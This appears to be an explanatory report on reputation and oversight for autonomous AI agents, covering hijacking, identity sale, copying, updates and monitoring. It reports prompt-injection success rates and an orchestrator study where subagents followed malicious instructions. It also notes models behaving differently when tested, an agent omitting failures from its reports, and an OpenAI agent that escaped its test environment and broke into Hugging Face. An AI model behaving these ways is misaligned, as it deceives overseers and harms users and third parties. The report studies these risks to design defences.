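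Newer models resist these attacks better in most published tests. VentureBeat and The Decoder report Anthropic's figures for two models released in 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for a third.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
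| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.9% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

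The tests differ too much to compare the percentages directly, but the results for Opus 4.6 show how much the setting matters. On the graphical interface, attackers reached 79% after 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, they would have reached it after about eight. Attacks evidently almost always fail on some tasks and soon succeed on others, so a model's average rate is a poor guide to how vulnerable a particular agent is.

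Low rates can also mean that a test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on long office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan, the firm behind the public contest, keeps its test current by repeating it with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August of that year.

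Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try often. Sending the translation agent 200 doctored contracts would cost $800 at $4 each. An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page that thousands of agents read pays nothing extra for each agent that reads it.

### Why a long record hides a takeover

After a takeover, most of the ratings in the average still come from before it. An agent with 2,000 good ratings and no bad ones has a beta score of 0.9995. If a thief then cheats 50 customers, who all leave bad ratings, the score falls only to 2,001/2,052, or 0.975. A fading average reacts much faster. With w = 0.05, a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, after 20 bad outcomes.

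The table shows how many bad ratings in a row it takes to bring an agent with only good ratings below 0.90.

| Good ratings before the takeover | Beta score | Fading average, w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 200 | 22 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 222 | 3 |

With the beta score, a thief can cheat about one customer for every nine good ratings on the stolen record before a buyer who requires a score of at least 0.90 turns the agent away. The longest records are therefore the most valuable to steal.

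One disadvantage of fast fading is that an operator that cheated 20 customers could soon look respectable again. After those 20 bad outcomes, 37 good ratings are enough to bring the fading average back above 0.90. Fast fading also gives false ratings more effect. At the median fee on Base, the three ratings that would push a perfect fading average below 0.90 cost less than a cent, while the 222 needed against the beta score cost about 60 cents.

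No formula can react before a rating arrives. Suppose the thief accepts 60 orders an hour at $4 each, and customers expect their translations within a day. The thief will have taken 1,440 orders, worth $5,760, before the first customer has reason to complain. A thief could do the same with a human seller's account, but a jump from seven orders a day to 1,440 is less suspicious for software, which can work on many orders at once.

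Buyers can also use a long record to judge what is normal for an agent. If 1% of an agent's ratings are usually bad, three or more bad ratings among any given ten would occur by chance only about once in 9,000 times. A marketplace that sees such a cluster could pause new orders and ask the operator what happened, without changing the long-term score. An attacker could trigger the pause with three false ratings, so the marketplace should count only ratings from paying customers. Buying three translations would still cost the attacker only $12, so the pause has to be short and easy to lift.

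### Expiring keys and revocation

Kirk recommends that agents hold only short-lived tokens for narrowly defined tasks, issued by an intermediary on behalf of a real user. If a token lasts 15 minutes, a thief who copies it has at most 15 minutes of access, unless they can also get the next token.

A security chip can make a key harder to copy by generating it and signing messages with it without ever releasing it, so a thief can use the key only while controlling the machine. Otsuka and colleagues describe a related method, SPIFFE, in which a server checks the properties of a running program before giving it a short-lived certificate. Neither method stops hijacking by content, because the redirected agent still has its keys and can renew its certificates.

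A thief who has the owner's key can transfer an agent's ERC-8004 token, along with its ratings, to another address. The token does not expire, and no administrator can reverse the transfer. The translation company could reduce this risk by having a smart contract own the token and require two keys, stored in different places, for any transfer.

When a theft is discovered, the operator has to cancel every credential the thief might have. In July 2018 an attacker logged in to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, as a maintainer of ESLint, a popular tool for checking code. The maintainer had used the same password on several sites. The attacker published a malicious version of eslint-scope, a trusted package, to copy the npm login tokens of developers who installed it. Those tokens could have given the attacker control of more packages. npm removed the malicious version within hours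 and revoked every token issued before then, because it could not tell which ones the attacker had. It estimated that tokens for about 4,500 accounts had been at risk, and found no evidence that anyone had used them.

Revoking credentials doesn't take back what an attacker has learned. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. They had infected an engineer's computer in June. Binance detected this, replaced the computer and reset his credentials, but the hackers already knew who his colleagues were. They infected another engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. The tool was useful to them because it was already trusted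 inside the company.

### Spending caps and fresh approval

A spending cap limits the damage from all three kinds of takeover because it works even when nobody knows who controls the agent. The translation agent can spend at most $20 a day on reference material, so if a hijacking goes unnoticed for 20 days, the attacker can divert at most $400 of that budget.

The company's cap doesn't protect customers who pay the agent. A marketplace could protect them by limiting the value of unfinished orders. The translation agent normally earns about $27 a day, and a limit of $60 would have cut the customers' possible loss from $5,760 to $60. The trust-graph systems that reserve capacity for each payment have a similar effect. With such a limit, though, an honest agent would have to turn customers away on an unusually busy day.

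The agent can ask its owner for fresh approval through a separate app before rare and serious acts, such as changing the payment wallet, deleting its memory or appointing a new administrator. This would have stopped the impostor in Shapira and colleagues' test if the app had recognised the owner by something harder to copy than a display name. Requests should be rare enough that the owner keeps reading them before approving.

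Approval works less well when the harmful act looks routine. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose actions close to the agent's normal work, such as marking an email as read. Requiring approval for every such action would make an email assistant useless. Li suggests giving the agent access only to what its current task requires and labelling everything it reads by source, so that its software can treat a line in an error log differently from an instruction from the user. It is difficult to decide in advance what an exploratory task requires.

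### Detecting changed behaviour

A buyer or marketplace can also test whether an agent still behaves as it used to. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test for the outside tools that agents use. When a marketplace first accepts a tool, it records the tool's answers to a large set of test inputs. Later it sends the tool a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the new answers with the recorded ones.

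Chen and colleagues followed 59 real tools for eleven weeks and found that seven changed their answers although their version numbers stayed the same. A change need not be malicious, so the marketplace would still have to investigate the cause. In an experiment with an agent whose tools had been secretly replaced, the test cut the number of tasks that used false data from 15 of 16 to nine. The agent completed as many tasks as before, so a count of completed tasks would not have shown the difference.

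The method works only if the tests trigger the changed behaviour. Two replaced tools always passed because none of the recorded inputs triggered it. A tool that answers correctly while sending the user's data to someone else would also pass. Agents are harder to test than most tools because their answers vary. Tests may also never catch hijacking by content. If a planted instruction affects only the conversation in which the agent reads it, the agent will behave normally when the marketplace tests it in another.

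### Restoring a victim's record

Suppose the translation company regains control after a thief has cheated 50 customers. Leaving the 50 bad ratings in its score would punish the company for work it didn't do and make the score a worse guide to its next translation. Deleting them would hide the theft of its key, which matters to a law firm about to send it a confidential contract. The marketplace could exclude the ratings from the score for translation quality and show the theft separately, with its dates and what the company has changed since.

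When an agent is hijacked by content, by contrast, the resulting ratings should count until the company fixes the weakness, because the agent itself did the bad work and might do the same the next time it reads a similar text. After the fix, those ratings describe an earlier version of the agent. The same applies to an agent that obeyed an impostor, since its failure to check who was giving orders could harm future customers.

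Any ratings the attacker posted from the hijacked account, good or bad, should also stop counting toward other parties' records. This requires a reliable start date for the takeover. An operator that chooses the date itself could set it too early, so that older complaints fall within the takeover period.

Some records have no clean version to restore. Moltbook closed its database four days after opening, so it had almost no earlier karma to restore. On ERC-8004, only the reviewer can revoke a rating, and the built-in summary can't leave out a range of dates, so readers who accept that an agent was hijacked have to calculate a corrected score themselves.

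### False claims of having been hacked

If a marketplace restores the record of anyone who reports a hack, dishonest operators will report one after every theft. The translation company's record was worth $7,600 in expected future profit in the earlier example, which was enough to deter a theft of $5,000. If q is the chance that the marketplace believes a false claim and restores the record in full, cheating pays when

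$5,000 > (1 − q) × $7,600

This is true whenever q is above about 34%. A marketplace that believed false claims half the time would no longer deter the theft.

Requiring the operator to compensate the victims before it gets its record back removes most of the incentive, because a cheat would have to return the $5,000. An honest company would also have to pay for a thief's crime to recover its record, but it might decide that's worthwhile. Repaying the $5,760 from the stolen orders would cost the translation company less than losing a record worth $7,600. Binance has promised to cover all customer losses from the theft it suffered. Insurance could cover companies that can't afford to compensate victims themselves. Compensation is less useful when nobody can measure the harm, as when a translator leaks a takeover price.

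The marketplace also needs evidence, preferably from a source other than the operator, because the operator could alter its own logs. A cloud provider may have a record of a login from an unfamiliar machine, and the public ledger shows where the money went. A payment that ends up in the operator's wallet is strong evidence against the operator, though a careful cheat would avoid this. If the agent's key never leaves a security chip, the operator can't plausibly claim that someone copied it. An operator is more credible if it reports the theft before any customer complains, but many real victims learn of a theft from their customers.

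A publicly known breach makes it easier to claim falsely that an agent was hijacked. Any Moltbook owner could blame an embarrassing post on the exposed database, and the breach would make that explanation possible but not prove it. It is even harder to judge a claim that an agent was hijacked by text it read, because the operator can produce the text but may have planted it. A copy that the customer signed when submitting the job would be better evidence, as long as the customer was not working with the operator.

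Many hijacking claims will remain uncertain. In these cases, the marketplace can mark the ratings as disputed, let the agent take small orders, and raise the limit as new customers report good work. After restoring an operator's credentials, it should also count that operator's claims. A second claim within a year suggests that the operator is either dishonest or careless with its keys, and buyers have reason to avoid it either way.

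## Copied, sold and updated agents: whether the record should carry over

Who or what operates under a name can also change with its owner's consent. The translation company may have good reasons to sell its agent, run extra copies of it or replace the model it rents, but the next customer could then be dealing with something other than what earned the 2,000 ratings. In each case the old ratings may no longer predict the agent's work, and somebody has to bear any penalties remaining from before the change.

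### Selling a good name

Economists studied the sale of reputations well before autonomous agents had them. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled firms whose only asset is a name that sums up their past performance. The model assumes that customers can't see when a name is sold, and under that assumption there are always buyers for names. Tadelis proved that no equilibrium exists in which only good sellers buy good names. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, explain that bad sellers have a stronger reason to buy a reputation because they can't build one, while good sellers can build one by doing good work and only save time by buying.

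Suppose several operators bid for the translation agent, which collects about 200 ratings a month. As before, its record earns $400 a month more than a blank one, and the discount factor is 0.95. A skilled operator could build an equally good record in six months, so the existing record is worth about $2,000 to that operator. A less skilled operator can profit from the purchased record until the average rating falls below 90, the law firm's minimum.

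| Average rating of the new owner's work | Time until a plain average falls below 90 | Extra profit in that time | Time with a fading average, w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 months | $740 | 3 days |
| 80 | 6 months | $2,000 | 7 days |
| 85 | 12 months | $3,500 | 12 days |

How a marketplace calculates its scores affects who buys the names. With a plain average, the mediocre operator outbids the skilled one for a name. The skilled operator still outbids the worst one, whose poor work shows up within two months. With a fading average, the skilled operator outbids both because they get too little use out of the name.

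Mailath and Samuelson (2000), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, found a related pattern in a model where customers see only noisy signs of how hard a firm works. Competent newcomers are most likely to buy an average reputation and try to improve it. Inept newcomers make more money by buying either a low reputation or a high one that they then run down.

The chance to sell a name can also give an operator who is about to retire a reason to keep working carefully. Hakenes and Peitz cite two models in which this effect reduces the temptation to slack. Filipovich (2000) studied several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers and found that trade in names didn't improve outcomes and could make them worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, found that high-quality sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, but that this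 trade can lower what a reputation earns them while they are still working.

Sorting works better when customers can see the sale. Hakenes and Peitz give the example of a German doctor who retires and sells the practice. Patients notice the new doctor, and according to a guidebook they cite, about 30% of privately insured patients, who bring in higher fees, then go elsewhere. In their model, a bad new doctor soon loses these patients while a good one keeps them, so good doctors bid more for practices with many such patients. This makes it reasonable for the patients to stay.

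That result assumes that patients learn how good the doctor is from a single treatment, and that a practice's reputation exists only among its own patients. A law firm buying its first translation relies on strangers' ratings and can't judge the work so quickly. The firm would benefit from seeing the sale, but still wouldn't know whether the new owner is any good.

### What the buyer of an ERC-8004 token gets

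Selling an ERC-8004 agent takes one transaction, which clears the agent's payment wallet address but leaves all 2,000 ratings in place. The standard, by De Rossi and colleagues, lets the new owner edit the registration file so that the agent's number leads to entirely different software. In Gatta and colleagues' terms, the standard provides a protocol identity but not an economic one, because it identifies the token but not the party that decides what to do with it.

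Clearing the wallet protects the new owner's income but does little for customers. Customers could look up the transfer, because the ledger records every one. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Xiong et al., 2026) lists these transfers with the ratings under each agent's number. But the built-in summary omits transfers, so a purchasing agent that reads nothing else will miss the sale. For that buyer, the market works like the one Tadelis modelled, in which sales are hidden, even though the information is public.

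A better purchasing agent would compare the date of the last transfer with the dates of the ratings. It shouldn't treat every transfer as a sale. A company may be moving its token to a safer address, and platforms such as Nookplot have registered thousands of agents and then transferred them. An auditor's signed statement that the operator is still the same could rule out a sale.

Penalties should stay with an agent's name when the name is sold. Otherwise a cheat could clear its record by selling the name to itself. This need not be unfair to honest buyers. If they can see the penalty beforehand, they will offer less for the name, so the seller who misbehaved bears the loss. Misconduct discovered after the sale is harder to handle, because the buyer has already paid full price. The buyer could protect itself by holding back part of the payment for a few months.

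### Tokens that cannot be sold

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* argues that the buyer of an identity inherits trust it didn't earn. It would prevent sales by making an agent's main identity token non-transferable, or "soulbound". An operator can link its agent's registrations on several blockchains to this main identity. Ratings count only while the link exists, but penalties remain after the operator removes it.

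RNWY, which advocates such tokens for agents, says on its blog that nobody can sell six months of good behaviour if the token can't move. It adds that the proof of control can't pass to someone else without the original keys. The simplest way round the ban is therefore to sell the key, though the buyer risks the seller keeping a copy. If a smart contract holds the token, the seller can remove that risk by replacing the keys that control the contract. The translation company's two owners could also sell the company itself, which would leave the token, the key and the legal operator unchanged.

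None of these sales moves the token, so the ledger shows no transfer. A ban would therefore push sales from a form that customers can check into one they can't. It would still deter some people from buying the cheap records that farms build up to sell, since few buyers would trust a farm to delete its copies of the keys.

The ban would also hurt honest operators, who could no longer sell an identity openly or delegate control by transferring it. TAP's proposer accepts this and suggests naming delegates in the agent's description instead. A company that suspects someone has copied its key could not move the identity to a safer account. It seems better to allow transfers and show two scores, one for work before the sale and one for work since. The law firm could then see an average of 96 from 2,000 ratings under the old owner and 70 from twelve ratings under the new one.

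### What a copy inherits

Gurney and Morstatter show in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) that copying an agent doesn't determine what the copy is in economic terms. They compare three arrangements but leave open when a copy should inherit a reputation, so the last column of the table gives the rule that seems to fit each arrangement best.

| How the market treats the copy | Who gets paid | What the copy takes over | Suitable rule for the record |
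|---|---|---|---|
| As a new supplier | The copy | The skill | The copy starts with no ratings |
| As a licensed skill | The original owner | Nothing, since a temporary program with no account does each job | All ratings go to the owner's record |
| As a successor | Whichever successor does the job | The skill and the original's standing commitments, but not its money or later history | All successors share the penalties |

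Gurney and Morstatter simulated all three with sixteen route-planning agents and sixteen exact copies, which completed 64 tasks for eight customers. The routes and completion times were identical in all three cases. The market had 40 participants when the copies counted as suppliers or successors, and 24 when they were licensed skills. Because every task succeeded, the simulation doesn't show what happens when a successor fails to deliver. It also didn't test incentives.

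The incentive to behave honestly matters most when a copy inherits ratings. The threat of losing a record worth $7,600 deterred the translation company from stealing $5,000. If each copy started with all 2,000 ratings, and only the copy that cheated lost them, the company could steal $5,000 through a copy, carry on with the original, and repeat the theft with another copy. Sharing penalties among all successors prevents this. Licensing does too, but only if the penalty reaches the owner, because a temporary program without an account has nothing to lose.

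Starting every copy with no ratings is safe, but it discards good evidence of the copy's skill. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes that an agent derived from another should get a new identity, new keys and its own permissions, but may inherit verified skills. Similarly, if a second company runs an exact copy of a translation agent, the copy could show the original's accuracy ratings, labelled as the original's, while building its own record of honesty.

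An operator can also put its established name on a copy. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) analyses firms that launch a new product under an existing brand. In its model, a good firm always uses the existing brand, while a bad firm uses it less often because a failure would hurt the brand's other sales. An operator's use of its name is therefore weak evidence that the copy is good, but only if the copy's failures would hurt the operator's reputation.

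### Copying memory does not copy authority

Every copy of the translation agent remembers all 2,000 jobs and can describe them accurately, so an agent's memories can't prove which one is entitled to continue the business. Zhao and Zhao state the rule as "Copying memory does not copy authority". They distinguish migration, in which one agent moves to a new machine or model, from replication, in which two agents run from the same saved state, and from forking, which creates a separately governed agent with a new identity.

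During migration, the old agent first stops accepting work. The system then saves its state, checks the saved files, installs them at the new location and runs further checks before the new agent takes over. The system also increases a counter, and cooperating services refuse requests that carry an old number, so a copy left running on the old machine can't keep acting for the agent through those services. An outside service that ignores the counter will still accept a copy with working credentials, so the operator has to cancel those credentials separately.

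*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, gives a forked agent the original's conversation history up to the fork, with permissions no wider than the original's. When a permission is a sum of money, copies should divide the limit between them rather than each receive it in full. If the translation agent can spend $20 a day, a hundred forks with the same limit can together spend $2,000 a day. Likewise, a $60 limit on unfinished orders would let a hundred copies owe customers $6,000 of work at once.

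### Ratings of copies are not independent

Copies also make a record look stronger than it is. Suppose 100 customers each rate a different copy of the translation agent. The copies tend to make the same mistakes, so the hundredth rating adds much less than the first. If every rating has the same variance, and any two have a correlation of ρ, then n ratings carry as much information about average quality as

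n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 ratings with a correlation of 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two.

At that correlation, half of the variance comes from something that affects every copy, such as whether the model can handle a new standard lease that many customers sent that month. The other half comes from the individual jobs. Averaging 100 ratings removes nearly all the variation between jobs but leaves the variation that the copies share.

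| Correlation between ratings | 100 ratings are worth | 2,000 ratings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

If the correlation between ratings is ρ, any number of them is worth at most 1/ρ independent ratings. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, reduces 2,000 ratings to the equivalent of 95. The same can happen to a single agent's record, since one model did all the jobs. A buyer with the same standard lease still learns a lot from those 100 ratings, because they show how the model handles that lease, but the formula matters to a buyer whose contract raises different problems.

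A fault in the weights extends the problem to agents that look unrelated. Suppose a model release misreads a Portuguese double negative, reversing the meaning of 1% of liability clauses. The law firm hires three translators with excellent records and compares their work. If each translator got 1% of clauses wrong independently, all three would get the same clause wrong about once in a million clauses. If all three use the faulty model without added checks, this happens once in a hundred. The translations then agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error, and the firm needs to know which model each translator uses.

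When one customer discovers such a fault, every agent on that release becomes less trustworthy, even those with no complaints. An incident record for the release could carry a warning for each agent's customers until its operator shows that its glossary or checks catch the error. The operators didn't cause the fault, so a warning about the model is fairer than bad ratings for all of them. But if an operator can lose business because of another operator's failure, it has a reason not to say which model it uses. Buyers could then assume that any translator that won't name its model uses the same one as the others they are considering.

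### Updates under an unchanged name

An update can change an agent's behavior even if the model stays the same. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes Kicker, a personal health assistant whose developers revise its instructions. They might encourage it to take more initiative, ask its owner for confirmation less often or write simpler reports on finished tasks. These apparent improvements can also change how Kicker interprets requests from outsiders or reports what a tool did. Simpler reports could raise its ratings by leaving out failures.

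Some agents update themselves. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that learns from practice trades and then revises its memory and its method of placing orders. When version 17 becomes version 18, the agent's name, owner and broker credentials stay the same. Tests of how reliably version 17 placed orders are still accurate for that version, but they don't support a claim about version 18. Under the paper's proposal, version 18 would need new evidence before it received the authority that rested on those tests, even if it were more capable.

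Undoing an update doesn't necessarily restore the old agent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that memories, search indexes, learned skills and files can preserve an update's influence after the operator removes the update. An operator that withdraws a bad update therefore shouldn't automatically get the agent's old score back.

### Reset, partial carry-over and re-testing

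The strictest response is to discard old evidence after every update. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes this and would make providers go through validation again whenever they change the software behind a listing. This keeps an agent from relying on old ratings after an update makes it worse, but it also penalizes every improvement. An operator that would need six months to rebuild its ratings has a reason to postpone security fixes or make changes secretly.

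A full reset after each update would also let an operator with a bad record start afresh, under the same name, by changing one line of the agent's instructions. An update should therefore never remove a penalty for theft, because the operator who profited is still running the agent. But bad ratings for a technical fault can stop counting once the operator shows that the update fixed it.

Partial carry-over keeps the old ratings but gives them less weight, like a forgetting factor applied once, at the update. The table shows how the translation agent's beta score changes if its new model earns ratings of 60.

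| Share of old evidence kept | Beta score just after the update | New ratings before it falls below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | 398 |
| 10% | 0.955 | 38 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 2 |

Giving old ratings 10% of their weight after an update hardly changes the agent's score that day, but any decline in performance then shows up in the score about ten times as fast. The agent's 2,000 ratings would count as only 200, though, so the law firm's minimum of 500 would exclude it until enough new ratings arrived.

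Some doubt about old evidence can also give sellers a reason to keep working hard. In one of Cabral's models, a seller that has proved it can do good work has no reason to keep making an effort, because nothing it does will change buyers' minds. If sellers sometimes change, buyers can never be certain, so the seller has to keep proving itself.

How much of the record should carry over depends on what changed and what the buyer wants to know. A new model is much more likely to affect how accurately the agent translates an indemnity than whether the company bills correctly. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) uses version records of this kind for mathematical models, listing which earlier results still hold after an update and which need rechecking. A marketplace could similarly carry over billing and punctuality ratings in full and accuracy ratings in part.

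This gives operators a reason to understate their updates. They could describe a new model as a minor fix, or divide a large change into many small ones. If 99% of the old evidence carries over with each minor update, 37% remains after a hundred updates, although nothing of the original agent may be left. The marketplace should compare each version with the one that earned the ratings, not just with the version before it.

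Re-testing lets reviewers judge an update on evidence instead of guesses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends targeted tests after minor changes and a new evaluation after changes to core behaviour. It also warns against accepting an update just because average benchmark results have improved. For the translation agent, a reviewer could have the old and new versions translate the same 150 past contracts and compare the liability clauses, where an error would cost the most.

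Operators then have a reason to hide what the tests might reveal. They can tune the agent to contracts they expect to see, or give the tested version to the examiner and a cheaper one to customers. Audits for swapped models catch the substitution only some of the time. Another option is to read the changes themselves. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) uses edits to an agent's skill files (instructions for particular tasks) to estimate whether the agent will seek more data than before. The study covers only this trait, in 63 skills from one repository, and warns that someone could use the same method to write edits that escape detection.

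All three rules work better if operators report their updates, and an operator will do so only if reporting costs less than the expected loss from hiding the update. Suppose an operator caught hiding an update would lose the whole $7,600 record. If reporting it leads to a full reset, rebuilding costs about $2,000, so the operator does better by hiding the update unless the chance of getting caught is above about 26%. If reporting costs only one month's extra profit, or $380, a chance above 5% is enough to make reporting the better choice. A marketplace that seldom detects hidden updates therefore has to be lenient with reported ones, but it can protect customers by temporarily limiting updated agents to small orders.

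## Using reputation to oversee agents

Limiting a newly updated agent to small orders is a form of supervision. A record can also help someone decide whether to admit an agent, and help investigators find out who is responsible after the agent does harm. These three uses need information about different entities.

| Use | What the record should describe | What goes wrong if it describes something else |
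|---|---|---|
| Admission | The operator, and the current model and configuration | If ratings follow the credential, a thief or a buyer gets in on someone else's record |
| Supervision | The current model and configuration, on similar tasks | If ratings follow the operator, a respected company's untested new model goes unchecked |
| Tracing | The operator in control at the time | If the record names only the model, investigators find a developer with thousands of customers |

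Tracing doesn't require a score. If the translation agent leaks a contract, the police can use a log showing which key signed which request, but the agent's average score of 96 won't help them. Tracing also has to work for agents that nobody has rated.

### Whether a good record justifies less supervision

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, treat trust and supervision as partial substitutes when a result is hard to check. They argue that trust should match a supplier's real abilities and that the amount of oversight should depend on the task. They note that monitoring an AI agent on high-stakes work can cost so much that hiring a person is cheaper. A track record that safely reduced the need for monitoring would therefore be valuable.

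Suppose an agent completes 300 independent tasks without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

The same steps give the 3/n rule for any number of tasks n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 tasks without a failure, the agent could still fail once in every hundred.

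Whether that is good enough depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose a bilingual lawyer charges $40 to check a translation and catches every serious error. The table shows how long the clean record would have to be before the law firm could skip the check, if the firm assumes the highest plausible failure rate.

| Loss from a serious error | Expected loss per job at a 1% failure rate | Clean jobs needed to skip the check |
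|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | 75 |
| $10,000 | $100 | 750 |
| $50,000 | $500 | 3,750 |

If no serious error went unnoticed in the translation agent's 2,000 well-rated jobs, its record is long enough for the first two kinds of contract but not the third. Using the highest plausible failure rate is cautious. The beta score for 300 clean tasks implies a failure rate of about 0.33%, and a firm that relied on such estimates instead would need about a third as many jobs.

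The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If one model did them all and the results have a correlation of just 0.01, 300 results carry about as much information as 75 independent ones. As a rough guide, this raises the limit from 1% to 4%.

It also assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones. Translating three hundred routine leases shows little about how an agent will handle a takeover contract, which is harder to translate and more tempting to leak. Tomašev and colleagues add that some actions, such as deleting a database or emailing an outsider, can't be undone and so need stricter safeguards than drafting an email. A good record is therefore a better reason to stop checking an agent's drafts than to stop requiring approval for its payments.

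Nor does a record limit what a thief might do after a takeover, even if it contains a million clean tasks.

An agent can have a good record because it was supervised. If a lawyer corrected its translations before customers saw them, the ratings reflect the lawyer's work as well as the agent's. According to research cited by Tomašev and colleagues, some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so an agent that behaves well while observed may not do so when unobserved.

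Relaxing supervision can also make cheating more profitable. In Gatta and colleagues' model, if an agent has a 5% fee and a discount factor of 0.8, its present and future fees are worth 25 cents per dollar of business. If supervision limits what the agent could steal to 10 cents per dollar, cheating never pays. If a good record persuades the buyer to relax its checks until the agent could steal 50 cents per dollar, cheating pays once customers entrust the agent with more than $40.

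### Random checks

A buyer can reduce supervision without ending it by checking a random sample of jobs. If it checks a share r of them, and every check is accurate, it catches each failure with probability r. The average number of failures up to and including the first one it catches is

1 / r

If a buyer checks a random 5% of an agent's work, the first failure it catches will be, on average, the agent's 20th. A higher failure rate only means that the 20 failures happen sooner. If each costs $1,000, the buyer loses about $20,000 before it has any warning. A hijacked agent that works quickly could cause all 20 before anyone reads the first report, so the buyer still needs spending caps.

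Tomašev and colleagues stress that one person can reliably oversee only a limited number of agents before fatigue causes mistakes. If agents produce 1,000 jobs a day and a reviewer can check 50, the reviewer can check only 5% on average. The reviewer can use the agents' records to decide where to spend that effort, checking new or recently updated agents more often and established ones less often. The agents must not be able to predict which jobs the reviewer will check.

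### When a trusted label decides who gets authority

Software often supervises agents. An orchestrator, for example, is an agent that divides a job among other agents, called subagents, and decides whose work to accept. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how labels naming the subagents' models affect these decisions.

In each task, an orchestrator could consult four subagents. One had a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction, while the other three served the user. The researchers could change the label the orchestrator saw for a subagent without changing the underlying model. For example, they could label another developer's model as a member of the orchestrator's own family (models by the same developer). The benchmark has 1,890 tasks, and the researchers collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations of orchestrator and agent software.

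In one run, a user wanted to free disk space with a program that would delete every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job of running it to a subagent that was falsely labelled as belonging to the orchestrator's own family. The subagent that really belonged to that family only inspected the program, and another subagent checked the result after the deletion.

The table gives results for eight orchestrators in OpenCode, one of three agent programs in the study. A model's tier indicates whether it is its developer's most capable model or a cheaper one.

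| Label | What happened | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | The orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family | The risky subagent received work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Family | Its response determined what the agents did | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model | The risky subagent received work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Tier | The risky subagent was in the first call | 12.3% | 33.9% |
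| Tier | The risky subagent carried out the work | 14.6% | 18.5% |

False labels affected whose advice the orchestrator obtained much more than what the agents finally did. Some of the difference may also come from the models themselves, because in the paper's worked examples the group of models behind the labels changed along with the labels.

When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still followed that response, or let the risky subagent act, in 72% of cases on average across all 16 systems. When all four subagents replied and contrary evidence arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

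Proving that the labels were genuine, by attesting the subagents' identities, increased final harm in two of the three programs tested with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. The harm score rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode and from 20.6 to 23.4 in Pi, and barely changed in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues think attestation made the risky subagent's label more credible. Hiding the labels improved results in 20 of 24 comparisons across several measures, but it reduced final harm only in OpenClaw.

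The experiment tested brands, not reputation scores, but a score, like a brand, is a label that an orchestrator sees before any work arrives. A buyer could use scores to choose which agents to hire, then hide the scores from whoever checks the results. A reviewer who doesn't know which translation came from the agent with 2,000 good ratings has to judge the text itself.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

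Tracing an agent requires thin identity, a link from its actions to someone who can answer for them. The evidence is often split among the parties involved. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. The attack traffic did not identify OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

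Many agents rent their models from a vendor, which keeps logs of each customer's requests. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find the right customer in those logs:

1. A victim reports an agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read.
3. The agent passes the text, or a version of it, to its model.
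4. The authorised body sends the vendor the canary and a narrow time window.
5. The vendor searches its logs for the canary and identifies the session and the customer's account.

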